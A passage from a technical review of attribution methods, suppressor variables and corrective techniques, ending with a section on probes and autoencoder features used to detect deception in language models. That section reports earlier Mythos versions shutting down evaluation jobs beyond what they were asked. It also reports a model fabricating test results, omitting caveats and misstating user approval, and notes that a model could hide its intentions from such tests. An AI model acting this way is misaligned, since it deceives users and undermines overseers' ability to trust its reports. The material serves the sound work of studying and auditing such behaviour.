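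A second experiment in *Feature salience* changed the lightness of the whole picture. The researchers took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and encoded them so that lightness was a separate input from hue and saturation. In the class-linked set, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Lightness was an even stronger shortcut. The class-linked networks had an accuracy of 0.97 on pictures with the same link and 0.64 on balanced ones.

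Dark and light pictures are equally informative for these networks. But every method except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in light pictures and less in dark ones, however the researchers had trained the network. Deconvolution came closest to the desired behavior. It gave lightness more importance in both dark and light pictures, and did so only in the class-linked networks. The difference was small, though, and deconvolution had not helped with the watermark.

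### Prominence and suppression

In these pictures, prominence affected the watermark's score more than suppression did, as the researchers acknowledge. With integrated gradients, the watermark scored 1.72 in balanced networks, where subtracting it could improve predictions, and 2.44 in networks trained without watermarks. If suppression were the main reason uninformative parts of a picture get high scores, the watermark should have scored higher in the balanced networks.

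The experiment does not rule out an effect of suppression on scores, because nobody confirmed that the balanced networks subtract the watermark. They did slightly better on balanced pictures than the networks trained without watermarks (0.89 against 0.87), but they could have done so by ignoring the top of the picture. The results for linear models still hold because they follow from the arithmetic.

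These findings also do not transfer directly to the credit or hiring records that most discrimination audits examine. An entry for sex has no edges to highlight, and marginal SHAP measures it from the average in the data instead of from zero, so swapping the codes for men and women leaves its score in a linear model unchanged. The findings matter more for medical images, because a lesion often stands out from the surrounding tissue and a map that highlights it may look right whatever the network has learnt.

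### Tests by other groups

Haufe is an author of all four studies above, so it matters whether groups with other assumptions get similar results.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined reliance by the network's behavior. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to one class. They then added the same mark to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as relying on the mark if more than 85 per cent of these pictures switched to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. An attribution map that highlights the tag in a normal network is therefore misleading by nearly anyone's standard.

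Attribution methods found the tag and the stripes in networks that relied on them, when someone knew what to look for, but they did less well with the blur. They also tended to highlight marks in normal networks. In a separate experiment, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to use, some with explanations and some with only its predictions. None of the explanations helped people notice a shortcut when they had not been told about possible shortcuts. Attribution maps did not help even those who had been told. The only explanation that helped them was a method that tests for a concept named in advance, and it helped only with visible marks.

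Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this. Adebayo and colleagues had measured false alarms by how similar the maps from normal and shortcut-reliant networks looked. Cardozo and colleagues drew ideal maps for pictures of simple shapes, highlighting the stripe for shortcut-reliant networks and the shape for normal ones. The similarity was still 0.990, almost the same as for maps of pure noise (0.996). At least for such simple pictures, the measure cannot be used to identify a perfect method. The experiment with people does not depend on this measure.

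For each of three marks, Cardozo and colleagues then trained 100 networks to rely on the mark and 100 not to, and trained a classifier to tell from a map which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time for a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise. It often succeeded even on pictures without the mark. The maps therefore contain more information about shortcuts than people can see, which is compatible with the weak signal in the watermark data. However, the classifier learnt from 140 networks whose shortcuts the researchers already knew, which an auditor does not have. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes a less demanding method, which compares how three models rank the regions of an image across a whole dataset.

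Some recent results are more favorable to attribution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment with pictures of dogs, ships and cars in which a patch appeared on a growing share of the dogs. As the networks came to rely on the patch, a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. But the patch became more common as it became more informative, and separating the two effects would require a balanced condition like the one in the watermark study. *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores whole concepts instead of pixels. Across 11 levels of an injected shortcut, the scores of real concepts fell as networks relied more on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 in two datasets. Both papers test newer methods than the five in the watermark study, but they report trends across many networks, which doesn't show that one map from one network would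 reveal the shortcut.

For text, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted words that gave away the answer and tested four popular methods in many configurations. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior found the planted words better than the recommended configurations did. A result for "integrated gradients" or "LIME" may therefore apply only to the settings tested, and Haufe's group mostly used the defaults.

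Independent tests support the narrower claim that attribution maps are unreliable for finding shortcuts. They provide much less evidence about suppressors, because most do not contain any. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) added a watermark and reassigned the labels so that a network had to use the watermark to be accurate. The watermark is therefore informative, and both camps would want it to score highly. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables with 20 features, of which five determine the target and 15 are pure noise. In its linear dataset, the correct score for an informative feature is proportional to the size of its marginal SHAP value. If the noise features are independent of the informative ones, a model cannot use them to correct those features, and both camps would give them a score of zero. Benchmarks of this kind can rank methods, but they do not test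 the cases on which the two camps disagree.

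## Whether attribution methods can be corrected

Suppressors get high scores because models use correlations between features, and most attribution methods ignore those correlations. Several researchers have tried to correct the scores by accounting for them. The simplest correction needs only a table of covariances, while the most demanding needs a causal diagram of the data. Haufe co-wrote most of the papers that propose or test these corrections.

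### Multiplying the weights by the covariances

For a linear model, the correction is the pattern, which an auditor can compute from the weights w and the covariance matrix Σ of the features:

```
pattern = Σ · w
```

To see why this removes suppressors, consider how least squares produces the weights:

```
w = Σ⁻¹ · Cov(x, y)
```

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ adjusts each feature's covariance with the target for all the other features, and this adjustment gives a suppressor its weight. Multiplying by Σ undoes the adjustment and leaves Cov(x, y), which is zero for a suppressor. The auditor could have computed this covariance from the data without looking at the model.

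The two steps cancel exactly only if the developer fitted the weights without a penalty. In the earlier example, x1 has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, x2 has none, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. A ridge penalty of 0.1 shrinks the weights slightly, to 0.65 and −0.35, and the pattern becomes (0.44, 0.04). The suppressor, x2, gets a small score because the model leaves in a little of the irrelevant variation.

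### Patterns inside a network

Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2017. To compute a gradient, software works backwards from the output and multiplies by the weights of each layer in turn. PatternNet uses each neuron's pattern in place of its weights, and PatternAttribution uses the product of the two. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen note in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) that both methods have shown weaknesses on the XAI-TRIS images.

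A small linear network suggests one reason. Let x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where the signal s and the noise d are independent and have variance 1. The network has two hidden neurons:

```
h1 = x1 + x2 = s + 2d
h2 = 2·x2    = 2d
output = h1 − h2 = s
```

The output has a covariance of 1 with h1 and 0 with h2, so all the importance goes to h1. The covariances of h1 with x1 and x2 are 3 and 2, and its variance is 5, so its pattern is (0.6, 0.4). PatternNet and PatternAttribution therefore give x2 a score of 0.4, although the output is uncorrelated with x2 and the pattern of the network as a whole is (1, 0). Each step gives the correct pattern for its own neuron, but h1 contains noise that only the next layer removes.

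Computing the patterns of all the neurons in a layer jointly would fix this. Gjølbye and colleagues give the formula for several outputs, which also divides by the covariance between the outputs. In this network, it leads to (1, 0). But the formula is exact only for linear layers, and each layer of a large network has many neurons whose patterns would have to be computed jointly.

### The curves of an additive model

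A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features:

```
log-odds of the target = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …
```

Many people consider such models transparent because they can plot each curve and see how the prediction changes with that feature. But a suppressor also gets a curve that is not flat. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose a correction called PatternGAM. It measures the covariance of each curve with the model's output. Because a curve can have any scale, it also refits each one separately:

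```
corrected curve = b · f(x) + c
```

Here b and c come from a logistic regression that predicts the target from that one curve. For a suppressor, b is zero and the corrected curve is flat. A companion method, PatternQLR, does the same for polynomial models.

A linear example, with ordinary regression in place of logistic regression, shows what the refit does. In the earlier table of two correlated features, x2 had a correlation of 0.2 with the target but a weight of −0.16. The refit multiplies x2's line by −1.28, which gives it a slope of 0.2, the same as the target's. If the correlation with the target is 0.31 instead, x2 has a weight of only 0.016 and barely affects the model's prediction. The refit then multiplies the line by about 20, and the corrected slope is 0.31, the same as if x2 were the model's only feature.

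In slides on the same paper, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show real cases of this kind from a model that predicts deaths in MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. One feature is a classical suppressor. Another is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction. A third predicts death by itself, but the model does not use it when the others are available.

PatternGAM can rescale a curve but cannot change its shape, so it cannot always separate suppression from information. Suppose x1 = s + x2 and the target is s + x2², with x2 standard normal and independent of s. The best model is x1 + (x2² − x2). The x2² term carries information about the target, while the −x2 term cancels noise in x1. The refit multiplies the whole curve for x2 by 2/3, so its minimum stays at x2 = 0.5. A reader who interpreted the curve as the target's relationship to x2 would conclude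 that the target is lowest there, when it is lowest on average at x2 = 0.

Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM significantly outperforms popular attribution methods and the usual reading of additive models on XAI-TRIS. They also applied it to MIMIC-IV and to COMPAS data on reoffending, to separate information about the outcome from suppression. The correct attributions for real data are unknown, so these case studies illustrate the method's output without testing whether it is right.

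PatternGAM starts from whichever curves the software finds, and these may also be arbitrary. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several ways in which different sets of curves can fit the same data, and urge restraint in calling such models interpretable. For example, if one feature is nearly a function of another, a developer can move part of one curve into the other with almost no change in the predictions. Additive models of similar accuracy fitted to the COMPAS data lead to different conclusions about whether there is racial bias.

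### Correcting the explanation of a single case

Gjølbye and colleagues' own method, PatternLocal, works for any model and explains one case at a time:

1. Fit a linear model to the original model's behavior around the case, as LIME does. Call its weights w.
2. Take the training records and give more weight to those near the case.
3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a small constant for stability.

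The PatternLocal paper illustrates its method with a problem in which features matter only in combination. Let s1, s2 and d be independent, and let the target be the sign of s1·s2. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. The best model computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), using x3 only to remove d from the other two features, so x3 is a suppressor. When s1 = 1, s2 = 2 and d = 0.5, the model's gradient is (2, 1, −1), and ordinary local methods give x3 a substantial score. The covariance of x3 with the local linear model's output is proportional to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so PatternLocal's scores are proportional to (2, 1, 0).

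This result is very nearly what an auditor would want. It removes the suppressor and keeps the two features that interact, even though neither of them is associated with the target by itself. (The statistical association property, taken literally, would require zero for all three.)

But the derivation uses the covariances in the whole dataset, while the method uses those among nearby records. Nearby records are alike in every feature, which weakens the correlations that the correction depends on. If all three variables have variance 1 and closeness follows a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to (2, 1.27, −0.36). With a standard deviation of 0.5 they are proportional to (2, 1.19, −0.65), and as the neighborhood shrinks they approach the uncorrected (2, 1, −1). x3 scored almost zero in Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation, which presumably used a wide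 neighborhood. With a wide neighborhood, the method removes suppressors well but describes the individual case less closely.

The width also matters for their benchmark results. They tried 200 settings for each dataset and kept the one whose explanations best matched the known correct ones on a separate set of images. They tuned the rival methods too, but several had no settings to tune. An auditor could not tune this way, because the correct explanations would be unknown.

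On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal did better than the other attribution methods in the XOR task and in the task where the shapes move. With moving shapes on blurred backgrounds, however, edge filters that ignore the model matched or beat PatternLocal. The most useful experiment kept the signal strength constant in the XOR task and gradually replaced independent noise with correlated (blurred) noise. Every method got worse except PatternLocal, which stayed about the same. The original XAI-TRIS comparison often changed the signal strength along with the type of noise, so this experiment is better evidence that correlated noise causes misleading attributions and that PatternLocal reduces them.

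Gjølbye and colleagues also used brain scans with artificial lesions, which a network had to classify as compact or irregular. They measured how far the importance would have to move to cover the lesions exactly, as a share of the largest possible distance. They also measured the share of importance that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better on both measures. They first included all regions of each scan, then only those with importance above 0.9 on a scale whose maximum is 1.

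| Method | Distance, all regions | Share outside lesions, all regions | Distance, top regions | Share outside lesions, top regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

When all regions count, PatternLocal barely improves on LIME and does worse than the edge filter. When only the top regions count, it has the shortest distance, but integrated gradients and gradient SHAP put far more importance on the lesions, though their results vary greatly from scan to scan. These figures do not fit the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The version published at NeurIPS adds a test on EEG recordings of imagined movement. Gjølbye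 and colleagues call the explanations in that test physiologically plausible, but plausibility is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

PatternLocal also needs enough training records near each case, and the records must be aligned so that a given region represents the same thing in each one. Brain scans in a standard position are aligned this way, but ordinary photographs are not.

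### Removing the correlations before training

If suppression depends on correlated features, a developer could remove the correlations before training. This is called whitening, and there are many versions of it. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five whitening and related methods on the smaller, 8-by-8 version of the XAI-TRIS images with blurred backgrounds. For each method, they trained new models on the transformed images and applied 16 attribution methods.

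Three of the five techniques made the explanations nearly as good as those on independent noise, averaged over all attribution methods and tasks. These three (sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation) keep each new feature as close as possible to an original one. Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped less. So did partial regression, which replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from all the others. The improvement was not consistent across attribution methods.

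The researchers also worked out what each transformation does in the two-feature Gaussian example, where x1 contains the target plus noise and x2 contains only noise. The ranking was the reverse of the one on images. Only partial regression removed x2 from the best classifier. The three transformations that did best on images left x2 with a non-zero weight.

The arithmetic helps to explain this. With the values used earlier for the Gaussian example, partial regression replaces x1 with x1 − 1.01·x2. That is already the best prediction, so the other feature has nothing to add. The suppressor has not gone away, since the subtraction now happens before the model sees the data. Sphering gives two mixtures:

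```
new x1 =  0.82·x1 − 0.32·x2
new x2 = −0.32·x1 + 1.64·x2
```

The best weights on the new x1 and x2 are proportional to 0.82 and −0.32, so x2's weight is smaller relative to x1's than it was with the old variables. But the new x2 also contains some of the old x1, so it is associated with the target, and its score doesn't break any rule.

This mixing of features may not matter much for images, because a whitened pixel still looks roughly like the original, but it matters a great deal for an audit. After sphering, the column labeled "sex" in the blood-marker data would contain part of the blood reading, so its score would not be a score for sex. Whitening also requires a new model, so it cannot correct an explanation of the model that a company already uses. Clark and colleagues conclude that it offers no fundamental protection against suppressors, partly because it removes only linear relationships.

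### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe think that no correction based on data alone can solve the problem in general, because the misleading associations come from colliders and data alone usually cannot show which variables are colliders. Their method, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), therefore requires a causal diagram. An ordinary Shapley value compares the expected target with and without feature x, given the values of a set S of other features. In cc-Shapley, someone sets those other features instead of merely observing them:

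```
ordinary:    E[Y | x, S]     − E[Y | S]
cc-Shapley:  E[Y | x, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]
```

The corrected method still averages over the orders in which features are added, and it still only observes the feature being scored. If it set that feature by intervention too, a symptom could never count as evidence of a disease, because changing a symptom doesn't change whether the patient has the disease.

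In their breakfast example, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60 units with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise in the glucose reading has a standard deviation of 10. For the earlier patient, with a reading of 140 after a breakfast of 120 units, the reading alone implies a 61 per cent chance of diabetes, and adding the breakfast lowers the chance to 0.1 per cent. The ordinary Shapley value of breakfast is half of that fall, or −0.31.

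Now suppose someone set the patient's glucose to 140, for instance with an infusion. The reading would then be no evidence of diabetes, so breakfast would have nothing to explain away. The chance of diabetes stays at 15 per cent whatever the patient ate, and the corrected score for breakfast is zero. Martin and Haufe prove that the corrected score is zero for any feature with no open path to the target in the diagram, so cc-Shapley has the statistical association property.

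Breakfast still affects the score for glucose. A glucose reading of 140 scores 0.16 after 120 units of carbohydrate and 0.66 after 20. Crediting the informative feature for the correction seems sensible, and it goes beyond methods that score each feature alone. In the earlier example where the target is the product of two features, cc-Shapley also gives both features a score.

The cc-Shapley scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, as Martin and Haufe acknowledge. For the patient with the heavy breakfast, the predicted chance is 15 percentage points below average, yet the scores are +0.16 for glucose and 0 for breakfast. Someone who had only these scores would think the patient was at increased risk. This makes cc-Shapley a poor choice for explaining an individual decision, such as why a bank refused a loan.

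Colliders can also reverse the sign of the attribution for a feature that does matter. In another simulation, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective. The corrected values made it look like a risk factor, and for this feature they equal the score it gets when considered alone.

### Simulated systems and protein data

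To test the idea more broadly, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and a target. In each system, they compared one feature's weight on its own with its weight after adding a second feature as context. When the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's weight substantially, but intervening on it left that weight unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal diagrams from the data.

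That last point is less encouraging than it sounds, because the algorithm works for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise and the researchers generated exactly such systems. The experiment also uses a feature's weight alone as the benchmark for collider bias, and in theory intervening on a pure collider must leave that weight unchanged. The experiment therefore confirms that the calculation works but doesn't test whether the result is the right measure of importance.

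The real-data example uses 2005 measurements of proteins in cells, with a causal diagram from the original study, to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. For a protein called Jnk, ordinary and corrected Shapley values showed similar patterns. High levels of PKC go with slightly higher PKA, but PKC's ordinary values were mixed or negative, and many cases with high P38 also got negative values. PKC and P38 both connect to PKA through colliders. The corrected values stayed closer to the simple associations and kept the slight positive one for PKC. The example shows that the choice of method matters in real data, but it can't establish which method is right because nobody knows the correct importance of these proteins.

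As written, the method fits two models for every feature and every possible set of other features, or about 10,000 models for 10 features and 21 million for 20. Martin and Haufe suggest that approximations could reduce this number but have not tested any. The method also needs a diagram that includes every common cause of the variables. Selection testing, the setting in which Horst named suppressors, violates this requirement on Kim's account, because a hidden common cause affects both test score and performance. In a discrimination audit, the two sides would probably disagree about the diagram, since they often dispute whether group membership lowers test scores or only correlates with them.

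### Other causal Shapley values

Several earlier methods also combine Shapley values with causal diagrams. The table compares them for the patient with a reading of 140 after 120 units of carbohydrate.

| Method | What it does | Glucose | Breakfast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley | observes all features | +0.16 | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| cc-Shapley | observes the scored feature, sets the others | +0.16 | 0 | +0.16 |
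| do-Shapley | sets all features, predicts the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley | sets all features, predicts the model's output | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | observes all features, causes first | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |

Do-Shapley gives every feature a score of zero because neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes. Those scores are correct if the question is what to treat. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues use the model's output, which both features affect, so breakfast gets a negative score again. Their variant that puts causes before effects would give breakfast zero, as it did for group membership in the biased hiring test.

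Asymmetric Shapley values, which Martin and Haufe adapt from the model's output to the target, look best here. They give breakfast a score of zero, their scores add up, and the negative score for glucose makes sense, since 140 is an unremarkable reading after such a meal. Martin and Haufe object to how the method treats intermediate steps. Suppose the target is an infection, which causes inflammation, which causes fever. Inflammation must come before fever in the order, and once it is known, fever adds nothing and scores zero. If the causal arrows ran the other way, from fever to infection, fever would come first and get a score. This could hide many useful symptoms in diagnosis, where features are mostly effects of the target, but for an audit of individual decisions it may be a smaller defect than scores that do not add up.

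### The audited model or its data

A correction that removes suppressors from an explanation may also stop the explanation from depending on the model. We can test this in the blood-marker example by changing the model while keeping the data fixed. Suppose half the patients are men. One model correctly subtracts 4 units from men's readings, another subtracts 6, and a third ignores sex.

| Score for sex | Subtracts 4 | Subtracts 6 | Ignores sex |
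|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, for a man | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Pattern (covariance of being male with the output) | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| PatternGAM, refitted curve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same for all three models. PatternGAM takes the shape of its curve from the model but the scale from the target, and sex carries no information about the target. The cc-Shapley score does not use the audited model. An auditor who used either would miss that the second model underrates sick men and that the third overrates healthy ones.

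Martin and Haufe chose this deliberately. They argue that an approach independent of any particular model is the most suitable way to show which features are relevant, because it uses the process that produced the data. They add that one could substitute the model's output for the target, and that for an accurate model the results would probably be similar. Adding the output to the diagram as an effect of all the features would not fix the problem with ordinary Shapley values, since colliders among the features would remain. Martin and Haufe's position is consistent for scientific discovery, where the model is only a means of learning about the disease. It is much less suitable for an audit, which usually looks for ways the model departs from the data.

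Gjølbye and colleagues also want to remove suppressors, but they compute their covariances with the model's approximated output instead of the recorded target. They argue that using the target would explain the task rather than the model. Their scores, like the pattern, would change if the model subtracted 6 units instead of 4.

Janzing and colleagues hold that a score should describe what happens when someone changes an input. By that standard even the pattern fails, since it gives sex a score of +1 in a model that ignores sex. Haufe and colleagues would reply that the +1 is informative, because it reflects men's higher outputs, and that the −2 for the correct model is the score likely to mislead.

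An auditor can distinguish all three models more clearly by using marginal SHAP and the pattern together than by using either alone. A marginal SHAP score of −2 with a pattern score of 0 indicates that the model uses sex and that its outputs do not differ by sex on average. Scores of −3 and −0.5 indicate a correction that leaves men with lower outputs, and scores of 0 and +1 indicate a gap that arises without the model using the entry for sex. Whether a gap is a fault depends on whether the disease is equally common in both sexes, which the auditor has to establish from reliable diagnoses.

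## Probes and internal features said to show deception

Auditors of language models face the same choice between weights and covariances, but their features are activations, the several thousand numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token (a word or part of one) the model reads or writes. Auditors search these numbers for signs of deception because a model's words may not reveal what it is doing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool such tests by hiding its intentions.

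The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher collects examples in which a model deceives someone and examples in which it is honest, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two sets. A difference of means is the average activation over the deceptive examples minus the average over the honest ones, and requires no fitting. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labeled examples, to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually name it after the kind of text that activates it most.

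### Probes on agents' transcripts

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests linear probes on AI agents that use tools under pressure. It divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts of Gemini agents, so it almost always ranked a transcript with falsification above one without.

That figure overstates how useful the probe would be in practice. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the transcripts with falsification when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent. A detector for all three kinds of deception had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9 per cent at the 2 per cent threshold. The false-alarm rate is also per turn, while the detection rate is per transcript. If one suspicious turn is enough to flag a transcript, and false alarms are independent,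 an honest transcript of 20 turns has a 33 per cent chance of being flagged at the 2 per cent threshold.

In this test, the researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to its layer 27. The result shows that GLM's activations differ when it processes text that a judge has labeled as falsification. That difference could be useful for monitoring, but it is not evidence about what Gemini's activations contained when it wrote the text.

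### Features in system cards

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to an online summary of the card's methods, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradient attribution to find which features had a causal effect. Another page of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and tracked features for deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested.

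Others have cited these features as evidence of risk. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, says earlier versions of the model took unauthorized actions. For example, the model was asked to end one evaluation job and shut down others as well. The institute adds that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

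In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic presented this kind of evidence using a natural language autoencoder instead of named features. The autoencoder describes the activations at one token in words. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts with this tool, looking for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

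In one chat where it could not run code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It reported testing two strategies and wrote, "In my runs v2 wins decisively". The tool's descriptions at those tokens included statements that the model "never actually ran it in the session" and that the passage was a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anthropic calls this pattern fabrication awareness. Other patterns included leaving out a caveat that the model's activations represented as important, and representing a user as having approved an action when the user had not. Anthropic did not consider any of these a sign of significant misalignment.

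The cases cannot show how common such patterns are, because the investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The descriptions may also reflect the knowledge of the model that wrote them, since Fel and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen when a separate model puts activations into words. In the browser game case, anyone reading the transcript could have worked out that no simulation had taken place.

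Even an accurate description shows only that the network represented something. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model handled a long conversation with a dependent user well, while the tool described the conversation as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The description alone does not show whether the model would have behaved worse without that representation. Fel and colleagues point out that a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it. A model may likewise use a representation of deception to avoid deceiving anyone. To find out whether and how a network uses such a representation, an auditor has to know which direction in the activations represents deception, and a detector that identifies deception accurately may still give the wrong direction.

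### Deception and role-play

Suppose that two activations depend on two independent things, the amount of deception in a text, D, and the amount of role-play, R:

```
h1 = D + R
h2 = R
```

The best probe for deception is h1 − h2, which equals D exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so it gives h2 as much weight as h1, although h2 contains no information about deception. Subtracting h2 removes the irrelevant role-play variation from h1, so h2 is a suppressor, like the heartbeat channel in the brain-imaging example.

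When deception rises by one unit and role-play stays the same, h1 rises by one and h2 does not change, so the true direction of deception is (1, 0). The difference of means points the same way if role-play is equally common in the deceptive and honest examples. The difference of means is thus the pattern, and the probe's weights are the filter. As with input features, the weights of a least-squares probe are proportional to the inverse covariance matrix times the pattern. This is only roughly true of other linear probes.

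Suppose an auditor applies the reliance test of Fel and colleagues to a readout, the later part of the network that produces the output. The auditor moves the activations along the direction for deception. The table shows how much the output changes per unit moved for four linear readouts, first along the probe's weights and then along the true direction.

| Readout | What it contains | Along the probe (1, −1) | Along the true direction (1, 0) |
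|---|---|---|---|
| h2 | R | −0.71 | 0 |
| h1 + h2 | D + 2R | 0 | 1 |
| h1 − h2 | D | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.4·h1 + h2 | 0.4D + 1.4R | −0.42 | 0.4 |

The probe wrongly flags the readout of h2, which depends only on role-play, and misses the readout of h1 + h2, whose output rises with deception. Both errors occur because a unit step along the probe's weights raises deception by 1.41 and lowers role-play by 0.71. The h2 readout changes only because role-play falls, while in the h1 + h2 readout the effects of the two changes cancel.

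A sparse autoencoder contains both kinds of direction. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder adds the feature back into the activations. For this example, a perfect autoencoder would be

```
encoder:  D = h1 − h2,   R = h2
decoder:  (h1, h2) = D·(1, 0) + R·(1, 1)
```

The encoder's weights for deception are the filter, and the decoder's direction is the pattern. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to test whether a model relies on it.

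The score shows whether a model relies on deception only if the decoder has captured everything that changes with deception. A readout might subtract deception out of another signal, as the brain-imaging classifier subtracts the heartbeat. If the decoder's direction covers only the activation being subtracted, the score is not zero, and an auditor could report that the model relies on deception when its output does not depend on it. Gradient attributions to features such as "strategic manipulation" can lead to the same mistake, which an auditor can't detect from the feature's name.

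### Probe weights and mean differences in real networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, studied the problem in image classifiers. Researchers often test whether such a network is sensitive to a concept by using a concept activation vector, which is usually the weight vector of a probe for that concept. Pahde and colleagues propose using the pattern instead. For each activation, they divide its covariance with the concept label by the variance of the label. When the concept is either present or absent, this gives the difference between the activation's mean with the concept and its mean without it.

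To find each concept's true direction, the researchers added concepts to images and compared the activations for the same picture with and without the concept. They printed timestamps on some pictures of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with a chosen wing or beak. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and in all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the probe's weights were. The probe, however, was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

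The comparison somewhat favors the pattern, because the average change between paired pictures is itself a difference of means. But it does show that the probe's weights point in a different direction, and Pahde and colleagues give two reasons for this. One is irrelevant variation, as in the role-play example. The other is that activations differ in scale. If one activation has values a thousand times larger than another, a probe needs only a tiny weight on it, so the weight vector can point away from the activation that contains the concept. Rescaling the activations first brought the probe's weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

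A wrong direction can reverse the result of TCAV, a popular sensitivity test. TCAV measures the share of examples containing the concept for which a small step along the concept vector raises the output. A share near 0.5 means the concept has little influence. For the last readout in the table, 0.4·h1 + h2, a step along the true direction raises the output in every example, so the share is 1. A step along the probe's weights lowers the output in every example, so the share is 0.

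Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the two kinds of direction in language models, though they studied reasoning rather than deception. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B work through questions step by step and saved the activations at each token. Then they asked each question again, this time for an immediate answer, and replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with saved ones. They trained 150 probes, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers in both models, to distinguish saved activations that led to the correct answer from those that did not.

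The cosine between two directions measures how closely they agree, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was typically 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of 73 and 77 degrees. In the role-play example, the angle is only 45 degrees. The pattern and the difference of means were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99.

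The weights also varied more with the training data than the patterns and mean differences did. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that agreed least. The typical cosine similarity between those two versions was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, and 0.99 for the patterns and the mean differences. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely separate questions might agree less. An auditor who interprets individual weights should expect some to change with the sample, even if the probe detects equally well.

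A stable direction can still be the wrong one for measuring reliance, since a biased estimate can also be stable. Fel and colleagues provide more direct evidence by proving that, for a linear readout, seven attribution measures all give zero under the same condition, when the readout's weights are at right angles to the concept's direction. These measures include gradients, deletion and swapping in another example's value. When the readout is linear, choosing the direction therefore matters more than choosing among these methods.

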